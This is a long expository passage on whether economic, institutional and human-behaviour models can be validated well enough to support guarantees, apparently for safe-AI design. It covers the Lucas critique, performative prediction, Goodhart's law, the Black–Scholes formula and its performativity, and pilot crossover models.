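The accounts balance in every row and determine household saving exactly. But they don't determine whether total income rises by 20 billion, by 10 billion or not at all, which the government would want to know before spending the money.

Unlike water, money can also be created and wealth can disappear, which weakens the comparison. When a bank lends someone €100, it records the loan as an asset and a matching deposit as a liability. The books balance, yet the borrower now has €100 that nobody had before. If house prices fall by 20%, homeowners become poorer although no money has changed hands. Accountants record the fall as a revaluation, and the accounts balance whatever its size. Because accounts balance by definition, they exclude much less than conservation of mass, which could have turned out to be false and excludes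 most of what one could imagine happening in a tank. Accounts are still useful for catching mistakes, such as a model of a closed economy in which every sector saves at once and nobody borrows.

### Haavelmo's car

To choose between the rows of the table, an economist needs a rule for how households behave, just as a plant model needs a constitutive relation. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used the example of a car to explain what such a rule needs before anyone can base a policy on it. Someone who drives the car on a flat, dry road and notes the top speed at each throttle position will get an accurate curve, good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But the curve doesn't show how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of thermodynamics and friction describe parts of the mechanism and hold whatever happens to the other parts.

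Haavelmo called this property autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. A relation is more autonomous the more ways the economy could change without disturbing it. A policy-invariant relation has a particular kind of autonomy, in that it stays the same when someone starts to act on it.

A relation can fit the data perfectly without being autonomous. Suppose, in a simplified version of another of Haavelmo's examples, that sales of a product follow x = 100 − 2p + R, where p is the price and R is the buyers' income, and that in every recorded year income happened to be three times the price. The records then fit the equation x = 100 + p perfectly. A shop that relied on this equation would expect to sell one more unit if it raised its price by 1, but it would sell two fewer if incomes stayed the same.

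Haavelmo also explained why economists leave out factors that they later need. A factor that can strongly affect the outcome may have no visible effect in the records because it hardly varied during the period they cover. Economists then drop the factor because a simpler equation fits just as well, and that equation fails when the factor changes.

### When the policy changes the relation

The shop's equation fails because prices and incomes stop moving together. The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), described a more troublesome case, in which the policy itself changes the relation. The large economic models of his time had the form

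y_next = F(y, x, θ, ε)

where y is the current state of the economy, x is the policy, ε stands for random shocks, and θ stands for the numbers that economists had fitted to past data. To compare policies, they changed x and kept θ fixed. But θ summarises how people decide to spend, hire and invest, and those decisions depend on what people expect policy to be. If the government adopts a new rule for setting x, θ will change too. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

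The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that the true relation, in per cent, is

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

because firms that see prices rise faster than they expected mistake this for stronger demand and hire more people. For years everyone has expected inflation of 2%. A planner who overlooks expectations fits the records and obtains unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, which is exactly right for those years. By this equation, inflation of 6% will bring unemployment down to 3%. At first it does. Once people expect 6%, however, unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%. To get back to 3% unemployment, the planner would need inflation of 10%, and then 14% once people expected 10%.

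The coefficient of 0.5 may not last either. In Lucas's model, a firm that sees its price rise cannot tell whether demand for its product has grown or all prices are rising. It attributes a fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of any price surprise to its own product, where τ² measures how much individual prices vary around the general level and σ² measures how unpredictable the general level is. If τ² is 4 and σ² is 1, the fraction is 0.8. If an erratic policy raises σ² to 16, the fraction falls to 0.2, and firms react only a quarter as strongly. The coefficient then falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and an inflation surprise of four points lowers unemployment by half a point instead of two.

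Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas re-examined a well-regarded estimate of how a tax credit for new machinery affects investment, which had assumed that firms regarded every credit as permanent. He used an interest rate of 14% and assumed that machines lose 15% of their value each year. At those rates, and leaving other taxes aside, a firm that buys a machine for 100, uses it for a year and sells it has a cost of 114 − 85 = 29. A permanent credit of 10% reduces the purchase price to 90. It also reduces the resale price, because the next buyer could get the credit on a new machine. The cost becomes 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1, a saving of 2.9. But if the credit is about to expire, the used machine still sells for 85 and the cost is only 17.6, a saving of 11.4. The same credit is therefore about four times as strong an incentive when firms know that it is about to expire. For a credit that is,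 on average, available for one year and then unavailable for five, Lucas calculated a ratio of about 4.5.

Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods. Forecasters ignored older data and adjusted their equations after every run of errors, which worked because people usually change their habits slowly. But he argued that this success is no evidence about what a new policy would do. An AI system that began to set prices or grant loans for millions of people would be a new policy in this sense. A world model that predicted the economy accurately before the system started could be wrong afterwards.

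Engineers' measured relations also fail when conditions change. A friction coefficient measured on dry asphalt does not apply on ice. But relying on the coefficient does not change the road's friction, so engineers can test the road before anyone drives on it. In Lucas's examples, people change their behaviour because of the policy, so relations measured beforehand may no longer hold.

Lucas thought economists might still be able to predict the effect of a new policy if it follows a fixed rule that people know and understand, by estimating how people respond to such rules. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effect of a series of unexplained decisions. By the same reasoning, people's reactions to an AI system would be easier to predict if its developers published the rule it follows and kept to it.

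### Models built on preferences and technology

After Lucas, many economists stopped fitting people's decisions directly and instead modelled what the decisions depend on. They assumed that a change in policy would not alter preferences, such as how much people value spending now over spending later, or technology, such as how much a factory can produce with a given number of workers. A computer can use these to work out what people would do under each policy. The standard models of this kind are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models because they follow all markets together over time while random shocks disturb them. In a widely used version by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, households choose how much to work and consume over an infinite future, firms set prices, and a central bank sets the interest rate. Economists estimate 36 parameters from seven data series, and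 17 of those parameters describe only the random shocks.

The approach resembles the way engineers combine a law with measured constants, but the constants are less secure. In the Smets–Wouters model, one constant is the probability that a firm can reconsider its price in a given quarter. If it is 25%, firms wait a year on average, and in the meantime they adjust only partly for past inflation. If a shop left its price unchanged for a year, the price would lose about 2% of its real value at 2% inflation and a third at 50% inflation. Few shops would wait that long at the higher rate, so the probability, which is supposed to describe the economy's structure, would change with the policy that economists want to study.

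Other parameters may measure the wrong thing. Spending and inflation tend to change slowly, which DSGE models usually explain with fixed habits and costs of adjustment. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) note in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* that when the people in such models learn from experience, some of this slowness comes from how they form expectations. A parameter treated as a stable taste may therefore reflect a way of learning that a new policy could disrupt.

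Economists who compare two policy rules also face a logical difficulty, because they usually assume that people expect each rule to last forever. If governments do switch rules, sensible people will expect further switches and act accordingly. For this reason, the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon objected that the method proposed by Lucas and his colleague Thomas Sargent is itself open to the Lucas critique. Grossman takes up this objection in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* and responds by modelling the government's choices as well, so that an outsider can no longer set policy freely.

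None of this shows how much the critique matters in a particular case. Keynesian economists tested whether changes in policy and expectations could explain the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and they mostly concluded that the causes lay elsewhere. Lucas himself expected some parameters to be reasonably stable, such as how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. A model that depends only on parameters like these could be good enough. But someone would have to show that each parameter stays the same under the policy in question, and they cannot do that using only records from before the policy.

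### The forecasting record

Forecasts are the most common test of economic models. *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (Edge and Gürkaynak, 2010) tested the Smets–Wouters DSGE model on the United States from 1992 to 2006, using only data available at the time of each forecast. The model's errors were similar to those of a statistical model and the Federal Reserve's staff, and often smaller. But all three methods did badly. The DSGE forecasts accounted for none of the variation in the next quarter's inflation. Six quarters ahead, the typical error was about 0.9 percentage points at an annual rate, so a forecast of 2% had a 95% range of 0.2% to 3.8%. Predicting the period's average inflation every time would have done about as well, although nobody could have known that average in advance.

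Edge and Gürkaynak do not conclude that the model is wrong. Inflation was stable in those years, possibly because the Federal Reserve counteracted every rise it could foresee. That would leave only surprises, which no model can predict. Similarly, if a thermostat keeps a room at almost exactly 20 °C, the heater runs longer on cold days while the temperature hardly changes. Someone who saw only the heater and room temperature records might conclude that heating has no effect. A model that forecasts poorly in such a period could still correctly describe what would happen under a different policy. However, its forecasts cannot distinguish it from a false model, so economists lose their main way of validating it.

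Agent-based models instead simulate individual people and firms that follow rules of thumb, and add up the results. Poledna and colleagues modelled Austria at full scale, with about 8.9 million people and several hundred thousand firms in 62 industries. They calculated most tax rates and spending shares from the national accounts, so that the simulated flows of money match the recorded ones. They started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and compared the average with what happened.

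Exact accounts for millions of simulated people did not make the model's forecasts of total output (GDP) noticeably more accurate than those of a simple equation. The model's typical error was about 0.5% one quarter ahead, 1.3% after a year and 3.0% after three years. An equation that predicts GDP growth only from its own previous value had errors of 0.5%, 1.3% and 2.9%. A DSGE model did no better, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Poledna and colleagues count this as a success, since earlier agent-based models could not compete with standard forecasts. Their model also gives detail that the simple equation cannot, such as how a lockdown affects each industry. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets and other features to it.

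The Bank of England's inflation forecasts were much less accurate after the pandemic than before it. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the typical error one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25, when the error two years ahead was 4.9. Inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than eight points above the forecasts of mid-2021. The Bank attributes about half of that gap to the rise in energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors.

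The Bank could not have foreseen the invasion, but after 2022 it knew about the energy prices, and its forecasts of inflation and wages were still repeatedly too low. Its report suggests that higher prices fed back into wages, and that firms and workers may have changed how they set prices and pay. If they did, the errors came from a change in the behaviour being modelled as well as from a missing input.

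In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared the Bank with six other central banks and found that their accuracy had worsened to a similar degree. He also criticised the Bank's main DSGE model, COMPASS, and warned that staff were using personal judgement to cover up problems with the models. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. In the Bank's own comparison for 2015–25, a simple equation based on past inflation had errors about 20% larger than the Bank's one year ahead, and outside forecasters' errors were about 10% larger. At two and three years there was almost no difference. For unemployment up to a year ahead, the simple equation was more accurate than the Bank's forecasts.

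AI forecasters may well improve on these figures, but past data are a poor way to test them. Text from 2024 records that British inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, so a language model trained on it could reproduce that figure instead of forecasting it. A fair test has to use forecasts made before the outcome is known, and these accumulate slowly in economics. Weather centres can check hundreds of forecasts a year, but the Bank of England publishes only four sets and has to wait three years to check the longest ones. Even an excellent record would have been achieved under past policies, so Lucas's objection would still apply to a new policy.

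### Economic models and the four contributions of physical law

Conservation laws give a plant model a short, complete list of state variables, limits on what can happen, and validity outside the tested data. They also ensure that predicting the plant's behaviour does not change it. Accounts list an economy's stores, such as deposits, debts and inventories, but these are not all of its state variables. Two economies could have identical accounts while people expect 2% inflation in the first and 6% in the second. By the equation in the Phillips curve example, inflation of 6% would then lead to 3% unemployment in the first and 5% in the second. Expectations are therefore part of an economy's state, but accounts do not record them. Economists can survey people about their expectations, although the answers may not match how people later behave.

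The accounts hold in any conditions, just as the mass balance holds at untested water levels, but there is no such assurance for the fitted behaviour. Suppose someone had validated the Bank of England's inflation forecasts on 2015–19 and allowed for three times the typical one-year error, or 1.8 percentage points. In 2022–25 the typical error was twice that allowance, and nothing in the earlier data indicated how large the margin needed to be.

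Economies fall furthest short on indifference, because people respond to a policy, to the policy they expect next, and sometimes to the forecast itself. Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models include the response to policy, which is never necessary in a plant model, but they depend on assumptions about how people form expectations.

Accounts are most like physical laws when they set limits that someone enforces. If a bank refuses all overdrafts, an AI purchasing agent with €1,000 in its only account cannot spend €1,001, whatever the agent or the sellers expect. A verifier can prove this from the payments in and out, much as it proves that the tank cannot overflow. The proof assumes that the bank's software works and that the agent cannot borrow elsewhere, just as the proof for the tank assumes there is no second inlet. The proof covers how much the agent can spend, but not how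 much harm a €1,000 purchase can do.

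## Institutions and predictions that change what they predict

Other predictions, like central banks' inflation forecasts, can change their own outcome. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and it fills up. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, the larger payments make default more likely. Social scientists call this reflexivity, meaning that the members of a system react to predictions or decisions about them.

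Reflexivity, where a prediction changes what it predicts, is different from complexity. The atmosphere is far more complex than a town with two roads into the centre, but tomorrow's rain will be the same whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. Better measurements and faster computers therefore improve weather forecasts. They are less help to a traffic app in the town, because how many drivers use each road depends partly on the app's predictions.

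*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that economic theory and statistics could not make forecasting possible, because any authoritative forecast would change what people do. A forecaster could try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the corrected forecast, and so on without end.

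### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, showed that this regress need not make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose that the forecast f and the outcome are both shares between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes f. The published forecast is correct if

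R(f) = f

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. One must exist if R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. The difference R(f) − f is at least zero at f = 0 and at most zero at f = 1, so it must equal zero at some f from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose some voters support the underdog, so that a candidate's share is 0.7 − 0.4f, where f is the published forecast. If a pollster publishes 60%, the candidate gets 46%. If the pollster publishes 46%, the candidate gets 51.6%. A forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%. In this case, repeatedly replacing the forecast with the resulting share also leads to 50%, because each error is only 40% as large as the one before.

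The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but to find it, the pollster still has to know how voters react. In more realistic settings, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved model economies may have no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think the theorem rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unrealistic.

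Jumps are common, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. Public employment services are a possible example. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes how people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment are more likely to get a place on a training course, which lowers their risk if the training works. Suppose that the risk is 60% without training and 30% with it, and that officials train everyone whose predicted risk is 50% or more. No single prediction can then be correct, because any prediction of 50% or more leads to a true risk of 30%, and any lower prediction leads to a true risk of 60%.

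A forecaster can avoid the problem by giving both numbers, 60% without training and 30% with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls a target "forecast-invariant" if, once the action is given, the outcome no longer depends on the forecast. A world model for guaranteed-safe AI needs the same conditional form because it must describe what follows from each action the AI system might take. But the two numbers are correct only if the forecast affects people solely through the officials' decision. If someone hears "60%" and stops applying for jobs, their risk without training rises above 60%.

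*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters don't need continuity if they accept a weaker kind of correctness. They choose their predictions partly at random and adjust them using observed outcomes until predictions and outcomes agree on average. In the example, they could predict 49.9% for a random two thirds of people and 50% for the rest. The first group gets no training and has a risk of 60%, while the second gets training and has a risk of 30%. Overall, half of the people stay unemployed for a long time, as the forecasters predicted. But the predictions barely distinguish people at 60% from people at 30%, and training everyone would have reduced the overall rate to 30%. Perdomo shows that predictions can pass a very demanding set of checks for agreement on average and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

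### Retraining until the forecast settles

In practice, developers rarely know how people will react. They release a model, collect new data and retrain it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, the paper after which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner named their survey, worked out when this process settles. Their condition has three constants:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift when the model changes. If the model's parameters move by a distance d, the distribution of the data moves by at most εd.
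- γ describes the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The larger γ is, the more steeply the loss rises away from the best parameters.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining doesn't change. A shift in the data moves the best parameters by at most β/γ times the size of the shift. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 under this condition.

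Suppose that newspapers publish a daily forecast of how many thousand packs of pasta a town will buy. Shoppers who fear a shortage buy more when the forecast is high:

outcome = 10 + s × forecast

Each day's forecast is the previous day's outcome. If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of s, so the condition is that s lies between −1 and 1. With s = 0.5 and a first forecast of 10, the outcomes are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20. With s = 1.2 and the same first forecast, they are 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4, and they keep growing. The equation has a fixed point at −50, but pasta purchases can't be negative, and retraining moves away from that point.

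Real sales cannot grow forever. If the shops can sell only 100,000 packs a day, the forecast reaches 100,000 on the seventh day and is correct from then on, even though the shelves are empty every evening.

A stable model can also be bad at prediction. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the largest error of any model.

Stability means only that no other model would do better on the data that people produce while the current model is in use. If another model were in use, people would behave differently, and its errors might be smaller.

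Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that developers can reduce a model's errors either by learning how people behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A video service, for example, could improve its predictions by narrowing its viewers' tastes. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would not detect this, because the two would match.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review extensions to several competing developers, populations that respond gradually, and people who lose trust after bad predictions. Another extension covers generative models that train on their own output, where retraining converges if the share of generated data is small enough. The 2026 survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* stresses that the original theorem guarantees nothing if any of its conditions fails, although retraining may still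 converge.

The basic theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, so people can react, but the way they react must be policy-invariant. In the pasta example, suppose one real shortage makes shoppers more nervous and raises s from 0.5 to 0.9. Retraining still converges, but sales now settle at 100,000 packs instead of 20,000. To guarantee that the shops never run out, a developer therefore needs a reliable upper limit on s, and knowing only that s is below 1 is not enough.

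### How strongly people respond

Researchers have measured some of these reactions. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the second position's average. A search company can therefore noticeably change what people click on by changing its ranking.

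House prices respond to predictions too. The US property website Zillow publishes an automatic estimate of each home's value. Shuyi Yu (2020) studied 120,482 properties sold around Philadelphia and found that sale prices respond to changes in the estimate that come from outside the local market. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu found that listings and sales respond to the estimate, and that Zillow quickly updates the estimate after a listing or sale. In their simulations, disturbances to the housing market faded, as they do in the pasta example when s is small.

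These studies show that people react, but they don't provide an ε that a verifier could compare with γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory in a simulation starting from real credit records, but they chose themselves how easily applicants could change their records to get a better score. *Performative Learning Theory* offers a more practical approach for traffic predictions. It bounds a model's future error using the share of sampled drivers who changed route because of a prediction, which a company can observe. That share could still change when the company releases a different model.

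### Institutions built to fit a model

Institutions seem easier to model than crowds of shoppers because people make, write down and enforce an institution's rules. In Edward Lee's terms, designers can build an institution to fit a model, as engineers do with a chip.

In a second-price auction, for example, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth €100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is below €100, a bid of €100 wins at the rival's price, and bidding less only risks losing the painting. If the highest rival bid is above €100, a bid of €100 loses, and bidding more could win only at a price above €100. Bidding €100 is therefore never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do. The auctioneer can prove this without predicting anyone's behaviour, provided bidders know what the painting is worth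 to them and care only about their own gain.

But the proof does not determine how much the seller will earn. When New Zealand sold radio licences in second-price auctions in 1990, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, as the rules required, because the next bid was NZ$6 and the government had set no minimum price. Bidders can also agree in advance not to compete. If three bidders value a painting at €100, €90 and €40, the seller should receive €90, but will receive only €40 if the second bidder agrees to stay away.

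Payment systems have a similar limit. A verifier can prove that no bank ever overdraws its account at the central bank, as with the AI purchasing agent's account. Suppose bank A owes B €100 million, B owes C €100 million, and C owes A €100 million, but all three accounts are empty. The central bank's software rejects every payment, although the debts would cancel out if it processed them together. Designers can add a procedure for settling such circular debts, but whether all payments go through by the evening still depends on how much money the banks keep in their accounts.

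In both cases, the proofs cover what the institution does with the bids or payments it receives. A guarantee about revenue or completed payments also needs assumptions about which bids or payments people will submit, and people consider the rules when deciding what to submit.

### Gaming, interpretation and new rules

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it to control people. This principle, now known as Goodhart's law, resembles the Lucas critique but is particularly relevant to institutions that base their rules on a measured number.

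*Counterperformativity*, by Donald MacKenzie and Alice Bamford, describes an example from credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2007–08. Many investors could buy only securities with high ratings. Banks bundled thousands of mortgages or other debts into new securities, which rating agencies rated using mathematical models. The agencies published these models and let the banks download them as software. Banks could then search for the bundle with the highest return that would still get the rating they wanted. Since riskier debts pay more interest, this usually meant finding the riskiest bundle that would get that rating.

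The default rates that Standard & Poor's 2006 model assumed for securities based on risky mortgages turned out to be about a hundred times too low. MacKenzie and Bamford consider these assumptions defensible given earlier experience, but argue that the banks' use of the model helped make them false.

Publishing a rule therefore has a drawback as well as the benefit Lucas saw, because people who know the rule can find its weaknesses.

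Written rules also need interpretation. In March 2012 Greece exchanged most of its privately held bonds for new ones worth much less. Some investors held contracts that would compensate them if Greece defaulted, and a committee of banks and investment firms had to decide whether the exchange counted as a default. On 1 March the committee decided that no default had occurred, but on 9 March, after Greece moved to force unwilling bondholders to take part, the committee decided that one had. A model of these contracts would have to include the committee's decisions as well as the text.

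Software can remove much of this room for interpretation, but people can still change the rules. In 2016 investors put money into The DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared digital ledger. An attacker found that the program paid out money before it updated the balance, and withdrew about $50 million by repeating the request. A verifier could have detected this flaw if someone had specified that nobody may withdraw more than their share. But no analysis of the fund's program could have predicted that, a month later, most of Ethereum's users would adopt a changed version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors.

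### A formula that traders made more accurate

The use of a model for pricing options first made the model more accurate and later may have helped to make it less accurate. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a given date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for the value of an option. Its inputs, such as the current share price and the interest rate, are all easy to find except volatility, which measures how much the share price fluctuates.

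Traders can use the formula backwards to calculate the volatility implied by an option's market price. Volatility is a property of the share, so all options on one share with the same expiry date should imply the same volatility, whatever their strike prices. Economists can therefore test the formula by comparing the volatilities that these options imply.

When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, call options cost 30–40% more than their Black–Scholes values, according to one of the first traders to use the formula. Prices soon moved towards those values. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, attributes this partly to traders who bought sheets of calculated prices from Black and used them to find pairs of options on the same share with different implied volatilities. They bought the cheaper option and sold the more expensive one, which pushed the two prices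 closer together. Use of the formula also helped to make one of its assumptions true, that traders can borrow freely to buy shares. US rules restricted such borrowing, but regulators made an exception for options dealers who held roughly the number of shares given by the formula.

These effects are hard to separate from those of the exchange's opening, which increased competition and would probably have lowered prices anyway. *Constructing a market, performing theory* credits both market changes and traders' use of the theory.

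Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, measured how well the formula fitted. He took pairs of options that differed only in their strike prices and chose whichever volatility made the larger of the two percentage errors as small as possible. In 1976–78 the remaining error was around 2%. For options on the S&P 500 share index with strike prices about 9% below and 9% above the index, it then changed as follows:

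| Year | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

That changed with the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the index fell by about 20% and index futures, contracts whose prices normally follow the index closely, fell by 29%. Under the formula's assumptions about price movements, the probability of the fall in futures was about 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

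The formula may have contributed to the crash. Many large investors used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which applied the theory behind the formula to limit their losses. It required them to sell more as prices fell. One investor can do this without much effect on the market, but when many do it together, their sales push prices down and trigger further sales. MacKenzie and Bamford call this counterperformativity, meaning that using a model makes the world less like the model. They concede that nobody knows how much portfolio insurance contributed.

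The formula's fit became worse after 1987 and did not recover. MacKenzie argues that this cannot be explained by a sceptic's claim that the formula was correct all along and traders needed a few years to learn it. The decline shows that the formula was not permanently correct, but it does not prove that traders' use of it caused the fit to improve or later to worsen. The crash may instead have taught traders that huge falls can happen. Rubinstein suspected this and wrote of "crash-o-phobia". Under either explanation, someone who validated the formula in 1986 would have found an error below 1%, and two years later the error was ten times as large.

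### Clearing houses after the crash

The crash also tested the clearing houses, which are among the most carefully designed institutions in finance. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers, so each deals with it instead of with the other. Traders must deposit money with it as security, and those who lose money in a day's trading must pay before the market opens again.

*An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) describes the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on the night after the crash. On a normal day traders owed each other about $120 million, but that evening buyers of index futures owed about twenty times as much. By morning $400 million was still unpaid. Leo Melamed, the head of the exchange, telephoned its bank, whose chairman happened to walk in during the call and agreed to cover the gap. It was 7:17, three minutes before trading was due to start. The rules made clear who owed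 what but could not guarantee payment.

The Options Clearing Corporation, which clears all exchange-traded options in the United States, later changed how it calculates the deposits. It had realised that a model based on the normal distribution (the bell curve) could make a crisis worse. Extreme price movements are almost impossible in such a model, so when one occurs, the estimate of volatility jumps and traders suddenly have to deposit much more. Those without enough cash may have to sell, which moves prices further. The corporation switched to a Lévy distribution, in which extreme movements are much more common, so one bad day hardly changes the estimates and the required deposits stay steadier.

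The corporation's economists fit the new distribution to market data, but they also chose it for the effect its use would have on traders. Engineers don't have to consider this kind of effect when they choose an equation for a tank.

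## Human responses: where regularities hold and where they fail

Shoppers and traders adapt to the forecasts and rules they face, and economists struggle to predict how. Pilots also adapt to the aircraft they fly, but *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) gives a formula that predicts how their methods change. It quotes two British researchers, Crowley and Skan, who in 1930 thought a mathematical theory of piloted flight was almost impossible because a pilot who had found the best way to control one machine would change his methods in the next. The formula is probably the best counterexample to the claim that there are no laws of human behaviour.

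### How pilots adapt to an aircraft

In the basic experiment, a pilot watches a screen that shows only an error, the difference between a target angle and the aircraft's actual angle. The target moves in a way that looks random, so the pilot cannot anticipate it. The pilot moves a stick to keep the error near zero, while a computer simulates the aircraft and records what happens. The experimenters can then change what the stick controls. McRuer and Krendel describe these results:

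| The stick sets the aircraft's | The pilot moves the stick in proportion to | Pilot's delay |
|---|---|---|
| angle | the error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| rate of turn | the current error | 0.14 s |
| acceleration of turn | how fast the error is changing | 0.43 s |

(A person with little training produced the figures for direct control of the angle, and a professional flying instructor produced the others.)

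The pilot follows a different rule in each row, but pilot and aircraft together behave in the same way. If m is the aircraft's angle, then in every case

dm/dt = ωc × error(t − τ)

so the angle changes at a rate proportional to the error a moment earlier. This is the crossover model. Engineers usually write it in terms of frequency:

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) = ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Yp describes how the pilot's stick movements respond to an error oscillating at frequency ω, and Yc describes how the aircraft responds to the stick. Dividing by jω represents adding up over time, and multiplying by e^(−jωτ) represents a delay of τ seconds. According to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), τ includes the lag of the pilot's nerves and muscles. The constant ωc, the crossover frequency, measures how strongly the pilot and aircraft together respond to an error.

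To measure ωc and τ, experimenters can build the target's movement from ten sine waves and compare the error with the stick movements at each wave's frequency. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham and colleagues, 1965) reports a series of experiments that tested an existing pilot model and made it more accurate. For a stick that sets the rate of turn, the fitted ωc is about 4.75 per second and the fitted τ is 0.18 seconds. If an error of 2° appears, the aircraft therefore starts to correct it after 0.18 seconds, at about 9.5° per second.

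Engineers can use these two numbers to check a design before anyone flies the aircraft. Pilot and aircraft together are stable only if ωc × τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Here the product is 0.86. Suppose new flight-control software adds a delay of 0.16 seconds. If the pilot kept reacting as before, the product would rise to 1.6, and each swing of the aircraft would be larger than the last. The pilot can prevent this by reacting more gently, but to bring the product back to 0.86 he has to reduce ωc to 2.5, which makes his corrections about half as fast.

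McRuer and Krendel list many such uses. Engineers used the model to trace the causes of oscillations that pilots had unintentionally produced in test flights, study landings on aircraft carriers, and compare designs for cockpit displays. The model is still in use, and MathWorks includes it in its aerospace design software.

The pilot's rule changes whenever designers change the aircraft, so it is no more policy-invariant than the fitted numbers that Lucas criticised in economic models. The combined behaviour of pilot and aircraft hardly changes, however, because the pilot always wants to remove the error and few rules do this well. The data support this explanation. A pilot's responses vary considerably between runs at low frequencies, where the variation barely affects performance, but much less near the crossover frequency, where it matters. When the simulated aircraft is so unstable that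 a lapse would mean losing control, the variation almost disappears.

### Outside the tracking task

MathWorks warns that the formula is valid only near the crossover frequency, and not for sudden steps in the target. McRuer and Krendel add other conditions. The pilots in their data were well trained, motivated and fully attentive to the task. The aircraft's response must stay the same, and the model describes average behaviour over at least five to ten seconds. A sudden equipment failure can violate several of these conditions at once.

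The crossover model also does not describe most steering. *Manual control cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2017) states that universally accepted models exist only for well-trained people who track a single error. Drivers and pilots can usually see some of the road or flight path ahead, so they can prepare for a bend instead of waiting for an error to appear. They can therefore steer well in many different ways, and researchers often cannot tell from the recorded movements which one a person used. *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2019) calls the crossover model "severely limited" for realistic tasks.

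### What Boeing expected of pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a safety assessment can fail because of an assumption about pilots. The aircraft's MCAS system pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In the original version, a single faulty sensor could trigger it. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake.

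In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists four assumptions that Boeing made, in line with the regulator's guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the force they had to apply to the controls.
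- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing concluded that a mistaken activation of MCAS was a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. In flight, the same fault also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

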